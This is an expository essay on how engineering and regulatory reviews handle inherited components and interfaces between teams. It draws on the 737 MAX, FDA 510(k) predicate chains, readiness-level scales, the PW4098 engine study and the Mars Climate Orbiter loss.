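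The 737 MAX only partly supports the claim that inherited components are neglected. The sensor is a clear case of an old component that was overlooked when its role changed. MCAS is more like the Genesis electronics unit, because engineers extended some of their trust in an earlier version to new equipment. A rule that focuses review on novelty fails in both cases, but more review of old parts would have helped only with the sensor.

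### Changes since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal* recounts that the Act tightened oversight of the FAA's delegation to manufacturers. The Act also required the FAA to re-examine how it amends type certificates. Since then, several new Boeing aircraft have gone through extended reviews, and industry executives have complained that the stricter oversight slows innovation.

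In June 2026 the FAA proposed to reduce some of this work by turning special conditions and exemptions it frequently issues into ordinary rules. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, this would make certification cheaper and faster while keeping aircraft at least as safe. Many of these special conditions and exemptions concern cabin interiors, evacuation, signs and security, as NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026) explains. The FAA later extended the public comment period.

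The proposal to turn repeated special conditions into general rules makes sense if special conditions are meant to deal with novelty. A cabin layout that the FAA has approved many times is no longer unusual, and nobody learns anything from writing the same conditions again. But the change does not by itself make anyone examine an old sensor that feeds a new function.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

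The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows most medical devices onto the market by comparing them with older ones, and some AI companies now use a similar argument for new models. To obtain "510(k)" clearance, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Laboratory tests and a description are often enough. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to run a clinical trial. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 2,825 clearances and 31 premarket approvals a year between 2008 and 2017.

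A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Small differences can accumulate along this chain until the latest device has little in common with the first, even though each device closely resembles the one before it. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* links this to the failure of some metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes.

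The chain may also start from very little evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for public data on the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two dated from before the present system, and six had no summary in the FDA's database. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results or clinical data. The FDA may have seen evidence it did not publish, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence supported the later meshes.

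Two 2023 studies in the medical journal *JAMA* examined what happens when a predicate has a history of problems. The FDA allows manufacturers to use a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, which indicates a high probability of serious harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Predicates were identifiable for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 (44 per cent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

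Every device in the sample had been recalled, so that percentage does not measure the risk. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also compared devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with matched controls. The first group was 6.4 times as likely as the controls to have a later Class I recall (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

The absolute risk may still be modest. Dubin and colleagues found that 0.8 per cent of 510(k) devices had a Class I recall during their study. If the controls had the same rate, a ratio of 6.4 would put the other group's rate at about 5 per cent.

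Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used a much larger sample and a broader definition of recall. They followed 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4 per cent had had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. A device was 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled if its predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than if they had none, with a wide confidence interval of 2.8 to 15.8 points.

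Only 0.8 per cent of the sample, or about 280 devices, had such predicates. Even if the predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Stopping manufacturers from using the worst predicates could be worthwhile, but it would not prevent the great majority of recalls.

Both studies are observational, so the link has several possible explanations. A new device may inherit the flaw that led to the predicate's recall, or it may belong to a type of device that is prone to recalls. Dubin and colleagues found that 16.1 per cent of radiology devices had been recalled, but only 2.6 per cent of physical medicine devices, and matching removes such differences only if the controls are similar enough. A recall might also lead the manufacturer and the FDA to watch related devices more closely and so find more faults.

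Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised two further industry objections in *Expert* (Schmitt, 2023): a recall often means a correction rather than a withdrawal, and manufacturers may have fixed the predicate before anyone copied it. The first objection applies more to Everhart and colleagues, since Kadakia and colleagues counted only Class I recalls. The second is reasonable, but if fixes usually solved the problem and passed to the new device, the difference would probably be smaller than the one Kadakia and colleagues found.

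Everhart and colleagues also found that recalls were slightly less common when even a device's newest predicate had been on the market for longer, which favours relying on old designs. A University of Minnesota summary of the research suggests that the safety of newer predicates may be less well understood. The difference was only 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of age, and older predicates may tend to belong to simpler kinds of device. Still, the finding is what one would expect if time in use reveals faults.

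The two studies show that a predicate's bad record is a warning sign and that manufacturers still use such predicates. Neither study measured how closely anyone reviewed the devices, and neither shows that fuller review would have prevented the later recalls. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA issued draft guidance in 2023 on choosing predicates and on when to ask for clinical data.

### The case for spending review on novelty

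The main argument for these rules is that they let reviewers spend their time on real unknowns. The FDA could hardly require clinical trials for another 2,800 devices a year without delaying useful treatments. The two technical staff the FAA assigned to each Boeing programme could not have re-examined every unchanged part of a 737, and trying would have left them even less time for MCAS.

A comparison of recall rates gives this argument some support, though less than it first appears to. Dubin and colleagues expected 510(k) devices to do worse than those with premarket approval, but found that manufacturers had recalled 10.7 per cent of the 510(k) devices and 27.1 per cent of the approved ones. Premarket approval is mainly for high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, so the difference suggests that the FDA mostly applies the lighter review where there is less danger. It does not show that a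 lighter review makes devices safer.

More review before a device is sold may also find fewer problems than people hope. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* covers research on high-risk devices by Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues, who found no major, consistent link between serious recalls and the clinical evidence manufacturers had submitted. Some of the review effort might therefore do more good in monitoring devices after they go on sale.

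Rules that favour proven designs also give manufacturers a reason to keep them. A small improvement is more attractive if it does not require the rest of the product to be reviewed again, and even Barley and colleagues, despite their criticism, take it as obvious that flight-proven systems reduce a mission's risk. But the same incentive can keep a design in use for too long. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the basic architecture of the 737's electronics had remained largely unchanged for 50 years, and that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support newer safety improvements. Boeing had argued for some exceptions from current standards because differences from the previous 737 might confuse pilots. The company assumed that pilots would move to the MAX from the older model, though some airlines had never flown a 737 before.

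The team recommended that engineers treat the whole aircraft as affected by a change until somebody shows otherwise, and then examine each change in proportion to its effect on the aircraft. A manufacturer could still leave old parts out of the review, but it would have to give a reason. Boeing would have had to explain why the sensor was no more important once it controlled a new function that moved the stabiliser.

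## What do technology readiness levels measure, and what do they leave out?

Once a US defence programme has identified its critical technology elements, assessors give each one a technology readiness level (TRL) from 1 to 9. The score summarises what engineers have demonstrated with the technology, and managers use it to decide whether a project can go ahead. It works reasonably well for new technology but is less reliable for inherited components, because a score assigned in one system may not apply in another, and two parts with high scores may still not work together.

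### The nine levels

NASA developed the scale in the 1970s, and the US Department of Defense began requiring it in new programmes in 2001. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) gives the definitions simplified here and the level the department expects by each of its three main milestones.

| Level | What engineers have done | Defence milestone |
|---|---|---|
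| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | |
| 2 | Worked out a concept or an application | |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function is possible | |
| 4 | Tested a component or rough working model in a laboratory | A: technology development starts |
| 5 | Tested a component or rough working model in a relevant environment | |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system or subsystem in a relevant environment | B: system development starts |
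| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system in its real environment | C: production starts |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it | |
| 9 | Used the actual system successfully on missions | |

A "relevant environment" is a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressful conditions of use. For a spacecraft radio, it might be a cold vacuum chamber. Somebody has to decide which conditions matter, and an assumption inherited from an earlier system can easily influence that decision.

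If a technology has not reached the required level at a milestone, managers can cancel the project, delay it, or waive the requirement. According to Olechowski and colleagues, the oil company BP requires 15 signatures for a waiver, but most of the organisations they studied had no formal procedure.

NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook, gives a system the technology readiness level (TRL) of its lowest-rated part. This draws attention to weak parts but does not show how much work they need, so NASA recommends separately assessing how difficult it will be to advance each technology. For example, a BP manager told Olechowski and colleagues that an entire blowout preventer was rated TRL 3 because nobody had tested its new valves under the sea. BP could have quickly raised the valves to TRL 5 by testing them in a pressure chamber.

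### Do the levels predict anything?

The best evidence for the scale comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covers 62 weapon programmes. Those that began system development with mature technologies, meaning TRL 7 or above, exceeded their development budgets by an average of 2.6 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for those that began with immature technologies. Olechowski and colleagues report that unit costs also rose by 30 per cent in the programmes with immature technologies, which finished an average of 20 months late, while the others finished almost on time.

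A year earlier, GAO had found much the same in a review of 52 programmes, with cost growth of 4.8 per cent for mature technologies and 34.9 per cent for immature ones. GAO reviews major programmes every year, so many of them probably appear in both reports, and the two results are not independent.

The difference is large, but it may not all be due to maturity. Only 16 per cent of the systems in the 2007 review had fully mature technologies at the start of development, which would be about ten programmes if GAO had data for all 62. Those programmes may also have been less ambitious. Olechowski and colleagues cite another study that found no significant correlation between formal readiness assessments and programme performance. Starting with mature technology may therefore help even if formally assessing its readiness does not.

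GAO's finding is a good argument for concentrating some scrutiny on new, immature technology. However, it concerns budgets and schedules rather than failures in use, and it cannot show what happens to old parts that nobody assesses.

### When a proven part moves to a new system

NASA describes a TRL as essentially a record of past performance, which makes it risky to carry a score over to a new project. If the architecture and environment of an inherited item have changed, NASA requires assessors to lower its score from 9 to 5, "at least initially". They may then raise it to 6 or 7 if they find the new conditions close enough to the old ones.

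European guidance is similar, but ECSS's *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017) uses an international version of the scale, on which level 6 corresponds to NASA's level 5. An unmodified product falls to level 6 if its original qualification tests were milder than the new project requires, or different. ECSS allows no more than level 4 if the conditions that matter to the product's critical functions have changed beyond what the earlier assessment covered.

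Ariane 5's guidance unit, for example, had already flown successfully on Ariane 4, so a manager who looked only at its record would have scored it 9. It would have looked like one of the safest parts of the rocket, with no obvious reason to pay for further tests. Under NASA's rule it would have started at 5, because both the rocket and the trajectory were new. To raise the score, engineers would have had to show that the unit worked in a relevant environment. If they had included the new trajectory in that test, they would have found the software error that destroyed the rocket.

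But an assessor could have accepted the earlier equipment tests as sufficient, as Ariane's engineers did, and raised the score without anyone running the trajectory. NASA's rule gives people a reason to ask what has changed, but they still need someone who knows the answer.

The scale is also poor at revealing latent flaws. The exciter that H3 inherited from H-IIA would have deserved a 9 on the older rocket because of its long flight record, even though it contained an overstressed transistor.

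A NASA staff member told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering whether a whole vehicle at TRL 9 should lose that rating when engineers replace a single part with a less mature one. NASA's written guidance implies that the vehicle should.

### Choosing what to score

An organisation can lower an inherited part's readiness level only if the part is on the list of items to be assessed. One common approach is to score everything in the product breakdown structure, a diagram that divides the system into subsystems and components. NASA recommends this even for early concepts, to avoid missing important technologies. Another common approach, used by US defence programmes, is to score only the critical technology elements.

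Scoring everything takes a lot of work. A consultant in the oil and gas industry described operators who listed "every nut and bolt" in a spreadsheet, and one BP project had scores for more than 500 components. A few doubtful scores may be hard to spot in a list that long. An inherited part will be on the list, but an assessor who is short of time may copy its old score.

Assessing only critical elements saves money and leaves more time for each, but it may leave out something important. In principle, inherited parts should not be missed this way. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines a technology as critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or "used in a new or novel way". An old technology can qualify if its form, fit, function or manufacturing process has changed, or if it will be used in a different environment.

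GAO also provides two lists of questions for finding candidates, and a technology qualifies if it gets at least one "yes" from each. The technical questions include whether anyone has modified the technology, whether it will operate in a different architecture or environment, and whether it could interact badly with neighbouring systems. The second list asks about possible effects on performance, cost and schedule. The Ariane 5 guidance unit would have qualified easily, and so would the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensor if somebody had noticed its new role.

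The people who answer the questions may be too familiar with the technology. GAO warns that officials sometimes disregard critical technologies because they have long experience of using them successfully. It gives the example of the Crusader, a mobile artillery system that the US Army began developing in 1994. The Army failed to identify all of the system's critical technologies, and the Department of Defense thought that the Army's long experience with some of them was one reason.

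This is fairly direct evidence that familiarity can keep old technology off the list, but GAO describes it only briefly and does not name the technologies. Its other example is weaker evidence. The US Navy left several technologies off the list for its Columbia-class submarine, but GAO attributes this to a narrow view of what counts as critical rather than to trust in old equipment.

The first list usually comes from the programme manager or the technology's developer, who may have reasons to keep it short. An independent team can add to it, and GAO advises the team to record why it left other technologies out. That record would be especially useful for inherited parts, because a later reviewer could see whether someone had compared the old and new conditions or had merely written "proven". But GAO also warns that listing too many technologies can divert money from those that need the most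 work.

### What users find most difficult

To find out how the scale works in practice, Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people at seven organisations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They identified 15 problems, of which seven concern the complexity of systems, six concern planning and review, and two concern the validity of the scores. An engineer at Alstom, for example, said he did not regard a technology as ready unless it integrated with what was around it, but the company had not found a way to include integration in its scores. A manager at John Deere had noticed that whoever favoured a technology tended to give it the highest TRL.

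*A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) then asked a larger group which of these problems mattered most. It received 167 usable responses, 113 of them complete enough for the ranking. Each respondent saw 15 sets of five problems and chose the most and least critical in each set. Every problem appeared five times, so its score could range from −5 (always chosen as least critical) to +5 (always chosen as most critical).

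| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Integrating components into a working system | 1.83 |
| Maturity of the interfaces between components | 1.47 |
| Changed components or a changed environment | 1.30 |
| Maturity of the system as a whole | 0.88 |
| Choosing which items to assess | 0.24 |
| Displaying the results | −2.67 |

The first four rows list the four highest-ranked problems, all of which concern the system rather than a single technology. The third is inherited parts in new surroundings, for which NASA had already published a rule. Choosing what to assess ranked eighth, though Tomaschek and colleagues caution that the scores in the middle of the ranking are too close together to compare.

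The survey measures opinions about which problems are critical, not how often they cause harm. Most respondents belonged to a professional body for systems engineers, who might be expected to worry about systems. They also chose to take part, after invitations went to about 5,370 members. Still, the result is believable because the scale scores technologies one at a time. In *Technology readiness levels*, a later journal article on both studies, Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) note that users still rank system complexity as the most critical problem even though researchers have already proposed remedies.

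### Scoring the links

The best-known remedy is the integration readiness level (IRL), a score from 1 to 9 for the link between two components. Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009), in *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition*, describe the levels in three groups:

- **Levels 1 to 3:** engineers have identified the interface, the components can influence each other through it, and they can exchange data that both can interpret.
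- **Levels 4 to 7:** the components can check that the data arrived correctly, control the connection, and translate data into the form and units they need. At level 7, engineers have verified and validated the link against its requirements.
- **Levels 8 and 9:** engineers have demonstrated the link in the complete system, and then used it successfully on missions.

Sauser and colleagues observe that many failed integrations never get past integration readiness level 3, because people assume that two components that can exchange data are fully integrated. Ariane 5 had roughly this kind of fault, because its main computer used a diagnostic pattern as flight data.

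IRLs could be especially useful for inherited components because two old parts may be connected for the first time. Each part might deserve a high TRL based on its own history, even though the connection between them has never been used. According to Sauser and colleagues, an earlier study applied the scale to several past projects, including Ariane 5 and the Mars Climate Orbiter, and found that it would have drawn attention to poorly integrated areas that other measures missed. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the people who developed the scale did the study and already knew which projects had gone wrong.

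The levels also suit some connections between components better than others. Their inventor, Brian Sauser, based them on a model of how computers communicate, so most of the definitions are about exchanging data. Little in them applies to a glued joint like the one that failed on H3 No. 8.

### One number for the whole system

Sauser and his colleagues also devised a system readiness level (SRL), which combines the TRLs and IRLs into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose two components are both at TRL 9, but the link between them is only at IRL 3. The calculation has three steps:

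1. Divide every score by 9. Each component becomes 1 and the link becomes 0.33. By convention, each component also has a perfect link to itself, worth 1.
2. For each component, multiply the value of each link by the value of the component at its other end. Add the results and divide by the number of links, including the link to itself. Here that gives (1 × 1 + 0.33 × 1) ÷ 2, or about 0.67.
3. Average the results for all the components. Both are 0.67, so the SRL is also 0.67.

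An assessment that used only TRLs and assumed the link was sound would give this system a perfect score, so the SRL does add information that the TRLs lack. But its arithmetic is hard to justify. TRLs and IRLs are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. Level 8 is better than level 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as good. Multiplying and averaging these numbers treats the gaps between them as real quantities.

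This can change which system looks better. Two components at TRL 7 with a link at IRL 7 have an SRL of 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 in the first example. If a link at level 3 were worth 0.40 instead of 0.33, the levels would stay in the same order, since level 4 is worth 0.44. But the first system would then score 0.70 and rank higher, even though neither system had changed.

Averaging can also hide a bad link. If ten components in a row are all at TRL 9, and every link is at IRL 9 except one in the middle at IRL 3, the SRL is 0.96. That looks excellent, but the one bad link could make the whole system fail.

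Olechowski and colleagues report further objections from Jimenez and Mavris, who doubt that IRLs apply to every kind of system and that they are independent of TRLs. The definitions seem to justify the second doubt, because a link cannot reach IRL 9 unless the components it joins have reached TRL 9. Engineers at John Deere tried the SRL on one project and gave up when, one of them said, "the math […] didn't work".

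### Alternatives to the formula

Jimenez and Mavris propose adding integration requirements to the definition of each TRL, so that a component could reach a level only if engineers had also integrated it to the corresponding degree. NASA's guidance already does part of this. If engineers have never put a set of parts together, the assembled unit gets a lower TRL than the parts, and experienced staff judge how much lower. Using judgement avoids the formula's false precision, but it relies on staff noticing when an old part is being combined with parts it hasn't been used with before.

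Another approach is to keep the information about each link separate. Brady made a grid of the links between components and marked each link by its importance and the immaturity of the technologies it joins. Managers can see where the risks are, which an average would not show. However, the grid bases risk on the maturity of the components, so a new link between two parts at TRL 9 would look safe unless someone had first lowered the parts' scores.

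The simplest option may be to list the IRLs and look at the lowest, much as NASA does with TRLs. In the row of ten components, the link at IRL 3 would top the list. Such a list cannot rank whole projects, but it avoids multiplying ordinal scores.

### Where practice stands

Integration readiness levels (IRLs) are much less widely used than TRLs. In April 2024 the US National Academies held a workshop for the Army, which did not formally use IRLs but was considering them. National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) records the views of individual participants, not a consensus. Steven Hirshorn, a chief engineer at NASA, said that the TRL was the only readiness scale in NASA's policy, though some groups there also used IRLs. To check integration, NASA relies on documents that define each interface and on tests of the assembled system.

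Hirshorn did not think an equation for combining the scores would be practical or useful. Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the workshop's planners, agreed. She said that the right weights would vary between missions and that a single equation for all missions could be dangerous.

Participants were more positive about IRLs as a shared vocabulary. Kory Matthews, a retired Boeing manager, said they had helped the company find and solve problems at important interfaces early in development. Several participants opposed making them a formal requirement because this would add paperwork and delay. Scott Fisher, who had worked on integrating a military AI system, said the generic levels did not help with such systems at all and that AI would need its own versions.

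A manager from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory said that requiring a particular TRL by a certain review had limited the new technology that missions adopted. If so, the requirement gives projects another reason to choose inherited parts and not to reassess their old scores.

Pinelis and others thought IRLs also leave out people and their training. An interface can score well even if neither side's team thinks checking it is their job.

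## Who checks the boundary between two teams' work?

An integration score is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and on many projects nobody is clearly responsible for those checks. The teams on either side of a link between two components each design, test and answer for their own component. The link itself may exist only in an interface document that lists what must pass between the components, such as loads, voltages, file formats and units.

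Suppose one team writes a program that produces a data file, another writes the program that reads it, and both work from a document that specifies the file's format. The first team checks its program against the document. The second makes a sample file that follows the document and confirms that its program can read it. Both teams can then report that they have verified the interface, although nobody has fed a real file from the first program into the second. If the first team misread the document, the second team's tests cannot reveal the mistake, because the sample file does not contain it. If the document leaves something out, both teams can follow it correctly and still produce programs that do not work together.

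An end-to-end test, which runs the real components together, would catch many of these errors. But both components have to be ready at the same time, and each team can reasonably expect the other to arrange the test. There was a similar gap in the checks on Ariane 5's guidance unit. Its supplier met the specification, but the partners had jointly left the new trajectory out of it.

### Theories of neglected boundaries

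The best-known theory, now called Conway's law, comes from the computer scientist Melvin Conway. In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) argued that an organisation's designs inevitably copy the structure of its communications. If two groups rarely talk, their parts of the system will probably meet at an interface that neither group understands well. The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper on the grounds, Conway recalls on his website, that he had not proved his thesis.

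The evidence for the law is mixed. A related idea, the "mirroring hypothesis", holds that firms with more modular products also have more modular organisations. Leo notes "growing contradictory evidence" about it in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*. Even if the law doesn't hold everywhere, boundaries between teams can still cause problems, because people who never talk are less likely to discover that their parts do not fit.

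In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark sought to explain why established firms struggle when familiar parts are put together in a new way. They distinguished knowledge of components from knowledge of how the components fit together. Once a design settles down, the second kind becomes part of the firm's routines, such as who consults whom and what they ask. These routines save time while the arrangement of components stays the same, but they can keep people from noticing when it changes.

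Their main example was the equipment that chipmakers use to align a patterned mask with a silicon wafer. Kasper Instruments did well with machines that pressed the mask against the wafer, then struggled with a later type that left a small gap between them. Its engineers examined Canon's successful machine of the later type and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Most of the parts were familiar, but the gap changed how they had to work together.

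Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer proposed a more general cause in *Coordination Neglect* (2000). They argued that people who organise work focus on dividing it and think too little about how to put the results back together, and that people overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share. If this is right, teams will neglect boundaries even when nothing about the product has changed, whereas Henderson and Clark's theory predicts trouble mainly when the arrangement of components changes. Both theories are plausible, but neither gives a figure for how many boundaries are neglected.

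### Counting unattended interfaces on a jet engine

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) gives such a figure for the PW4098, an airliner engine that Pratt & Whitney derived from an earlier model. The researchers built two grids, one showing which components depended on each other and one showing which teams talked.

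For the first grid, Sosa and colleagues asked design experts to divide the engine into 54 components, grouped into eight systems. The experts then judged whether each component depended on each of the others for its position, for structural support, or for a flow of material, energy or information, and scored how much each dependency mattered. This produced 569 interfaces out of a possible 2,862, counting each direction of dependence between two components separately. The researchers added up the sizes of each interface's scores and classed 250 interfaces as strong and 319 as weak.

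Each component had its own design team, so the second grid could have the same rows and columns as the first. The researchers surveyed key members of the teams about how often they had asked other teams for technical information and how critical that information was. They then laid one grid over the other. They counted an interface as unmatched when one component depended on another but its team reported no significant exchange with the other component's team.

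They found 220 unmatched interfaces, or 39 per cent of the total. The online supplement by Sosa and colleagues gives a breakdown, from which one can work out the share of each kind that teams did discuss:

| Type of interface | Both teams in the same group | Teams in different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% of 135 | 54% of 115 |
| Weak | about 72% of 96 | 45% of 223 |

About four in five of the unmatched interfaces crossed a boundary between groups. Strong interfaces were matched more often than weak ones overall, but for interfaces between groups the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In follow-up interviews, engineers said they had thought many strong interfaces with other groups were weak, so they had not planned how to handle them.

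The lowest share was for interfaces between different "modular" systems, which connect to only a few neighbouring systems. Teams discussed 36 per cent of these 110 interfaces. Engineers often divide a product into modules so that teams can work separately, and this result suggests that the teams may then become too separate.

Teams generally had much less contact across groups than within them, but once Sosa and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical models, the contact that did take place across groups matched the interfaces better than expected. Engineers seem to have contacted other groups when they saw a reason to, so an interface whose importance they underestimated could still go unchecked.

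Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such gaps with a requirements document that teams updated regularly. In two cases, teams kept to the document and saw no need to meet. If they had met, they would have discovered that their components passed loads to each other in ways the document did not define.

Sosa and colleagues also trace two of the programme's major setbacks to strong interfaces that teams had missed, probably in the same two cases. One put excessive loads on hardware in early tests, so engineers had to redesign parts and rebuild test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered it until the first engines had entered service, when it cost far more to fix.

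### When silence is reasonable

An interface can go unmatched without being neglected. The PW4098 was a derivative engine, so many of its interfaces were unchanged. Sosa and colleagues accept that teams may not need to discuss an unchanged interface as long as the organisation remembers how it works. They found that teams still discussed some unchanged interfaces because the interfaces were critical or because new people had joined.

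Some teams may also have obtained the information indirectly. The data suggest this happened within groups, where one team could pass on what it had learned from another. The study also left out six teams whose job was to make sure the whole engine worked, because they talked to almost everyone. Those teams may have checked some of the 220 interfaces.

But an inherited interface can also change without looking different. Many of the engine's components kept their old positions and dimensions, as intended, while the heat or loads passing between them changed. Teams in the same group tended to hear about such changes because they worked near each other. A team in another group could see from the drawing that the parts still fitted together as before and conclude that there was nothing to discuss.

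The count of 569 was probably also too low. In 74 cases, teams talked even though the experts had listed no interface between their components, and some of these conversations were about real interfaces the experts had missed. Pratt & Whitney later assigned some of the troublesome boundaries to particular teams, such as those involving the loads that spread through the engine when a fan blade breaks off.

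Sosa and colleagues studied one engine at one company, so the 39 per cent may not apply elsewhere. *Interplay between product architecture and organizational structure*, a later study of another large system, used the same kind of grid and estimated that a new architecture would require 55 new connections between the existing organisation's teams, an increase of 25 per cent. People who had worked on the old architecture would not have been in the habit of making those connections.

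### From missing conversations to faulty cars

The engine study describes a few expensive failures but does not measure how much missing communication affects quality in general. Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) tried to measure this at a large car manufacturer in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*. They used engineering change orders, the records that engineers file when they release or alter a part. These records list the parts and engineers affected, so they could be used to map the connections between a car's subsystems and the contacts between the people designing them.

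They gave each subsystem a "coordination deficit", which rises the more its connections to other subsystems exceed the corresponding connections between engineers. They then compared the deficits with warranty repairs, controlling for past repairs, the number of parts and engineers, and the share of new parts.

Subsystems with larger deficits had more repairs, but the effect was modest. For cars of the 2006 model year, a deficit one standard deviation larger went with about 0.17 more warranty incidents, or about 4 per cent of the average of 4.54. The margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 6 per cent. The difference between the smallest and largest deficits in the data would correspond to about 0.7 incidents, or 16 per cent of the average.

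An increase of one standard deviation in the share of new parts was associated with about 0.5 more incidents, three times the effect of the deficit. This supports the usual practice of worrying about new parts, especially since they had presumably received more attention and still caused more repairs.

Wallace Hopp, one of the researchers, gave a larger estimate in an article by Reliable Plant, attributing roughly 20 per cent of design problems to inadequate communication. Managers had told him that design accounts for about 40 per cent of quality problems, so communication would account for about 8 per cent of the total. However, the study shows only an association. A subsystem that is hard to design might have both a large deficit and many faults. The researchers also could not see phone calls or emails, because the company thought studying them would be too intrusive. Some engineers who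 appeared not to communicate may therefore have done so.

Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2011) report in *In-house Globalization* that the subsystems most at risk were those with a moderate number of connections. Design problems increase with the number of connections, but so do the resources the company devotes to fixing them. Everyone expects the most complicated subsystems to be difficult, and the simplest need little coordination. The ones in between can be complicated enough to cause trouble without attracting enough attention. Reviewers may therefore overlook a boundary for reasons unrelated to the age of the parts.

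### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it as it arrived at Mars on 23 September 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California calculated its path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a data file passed between the two groups.

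The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels, which gradually built up momentum. The spacecraft fired small thrusters to remove this momentum, and each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to update their estimate of the trajectory.

A written specification required the file to give each push in newton-seconds, but the program gave it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which read the figures as newton-seconds, underestimated every push by a factor of about 4.45. The board found that the program's developers had not used the specification properly, and that nobody appeared to have tested the program from end to end.

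Several warning signs appeared during the flight:

- For the first four months, the navigators could not use the files at all because of formatting errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation. They relied on emails from the contractor about when the thrusters had fired, and estimated the effects themselves.
- In April 1999 they began using the corrected files. Within a week it was apparent that these underestimated the effect of the firings.
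- As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path in three ways. The calculation that used only Doppler measurements consistently put the path closer to the planet, and nobody resolved the disagreement.

The navigators had some excuse for not finding the cause, because Doppler measurements show motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways to that line. But they discussed the conflicting data by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting anomalies, which might have obliged somebody to find an answer.

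The navigators also lacked information that the spacecraft engineers had. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the orbiter had a solar panel on only one side and sunlight tended to turn it. The engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel this effect, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The orbiter also calculated the thrusters' pushes itself, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. Comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

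In mid-September the navigators expected the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. An hour before arrival, their estimate was as low as 110 kilometres, still above the 80-kilometre minimum the orbiter could survive. It came within about 57 kilometres. Four days later the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days after that the mistake in the units came to light. The search was easier because they knew by then that something had gone badly wrong, but it did not need any new technology.

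Inheritance played a part, though perhaps a small one. The navigators assumed that the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar panels. NASA thought this assumption might have contributed to their poor communication with other teams and had apparently led them to learn too little about the new spacecraft. But they also knew too little because they had joined the project shortly before launch, had not attended its main design reviews, and were supporting three missions at once.

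Lockheed Martin produced the faulty file, but JPL did not blame the contractor alone. In the news story *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, JPL manager Tom Gavin called the failure "an end-to-end process problem" and said JPL's own checks should have caught the error. This seems fair, because the specification gave both groups a standard to check against.

### Boundaries with people who have left

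On Mars Climate Orbiter, the people on both sides of the boundary were still working and could have asked each other questions. A project that inherits a component may not have that option, because the original designers have left. A new engineer can still read their documents, but has to know what might be missing from them.

Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes a software filter that engineers included in the Centaur upper stage of Titan IV, an American military rocket, early in the design of the first Milstar communications satellite. The satellite's manufacturer later found that the filter was not needed, but the project kept it for "consistency", much as Ariane 5's engineers kept the alignment function.

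In 1999 an engineer entered a wrong constant for this filter, and the rocket left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit. Several people each handled part of the process for preparing such constants, but investigators could not find anyone in charge of the whole process. On launch day, the software showed a roll rate of zero when it should have detected the Earth's rotation, but nobody had the job of monitoring that reading.

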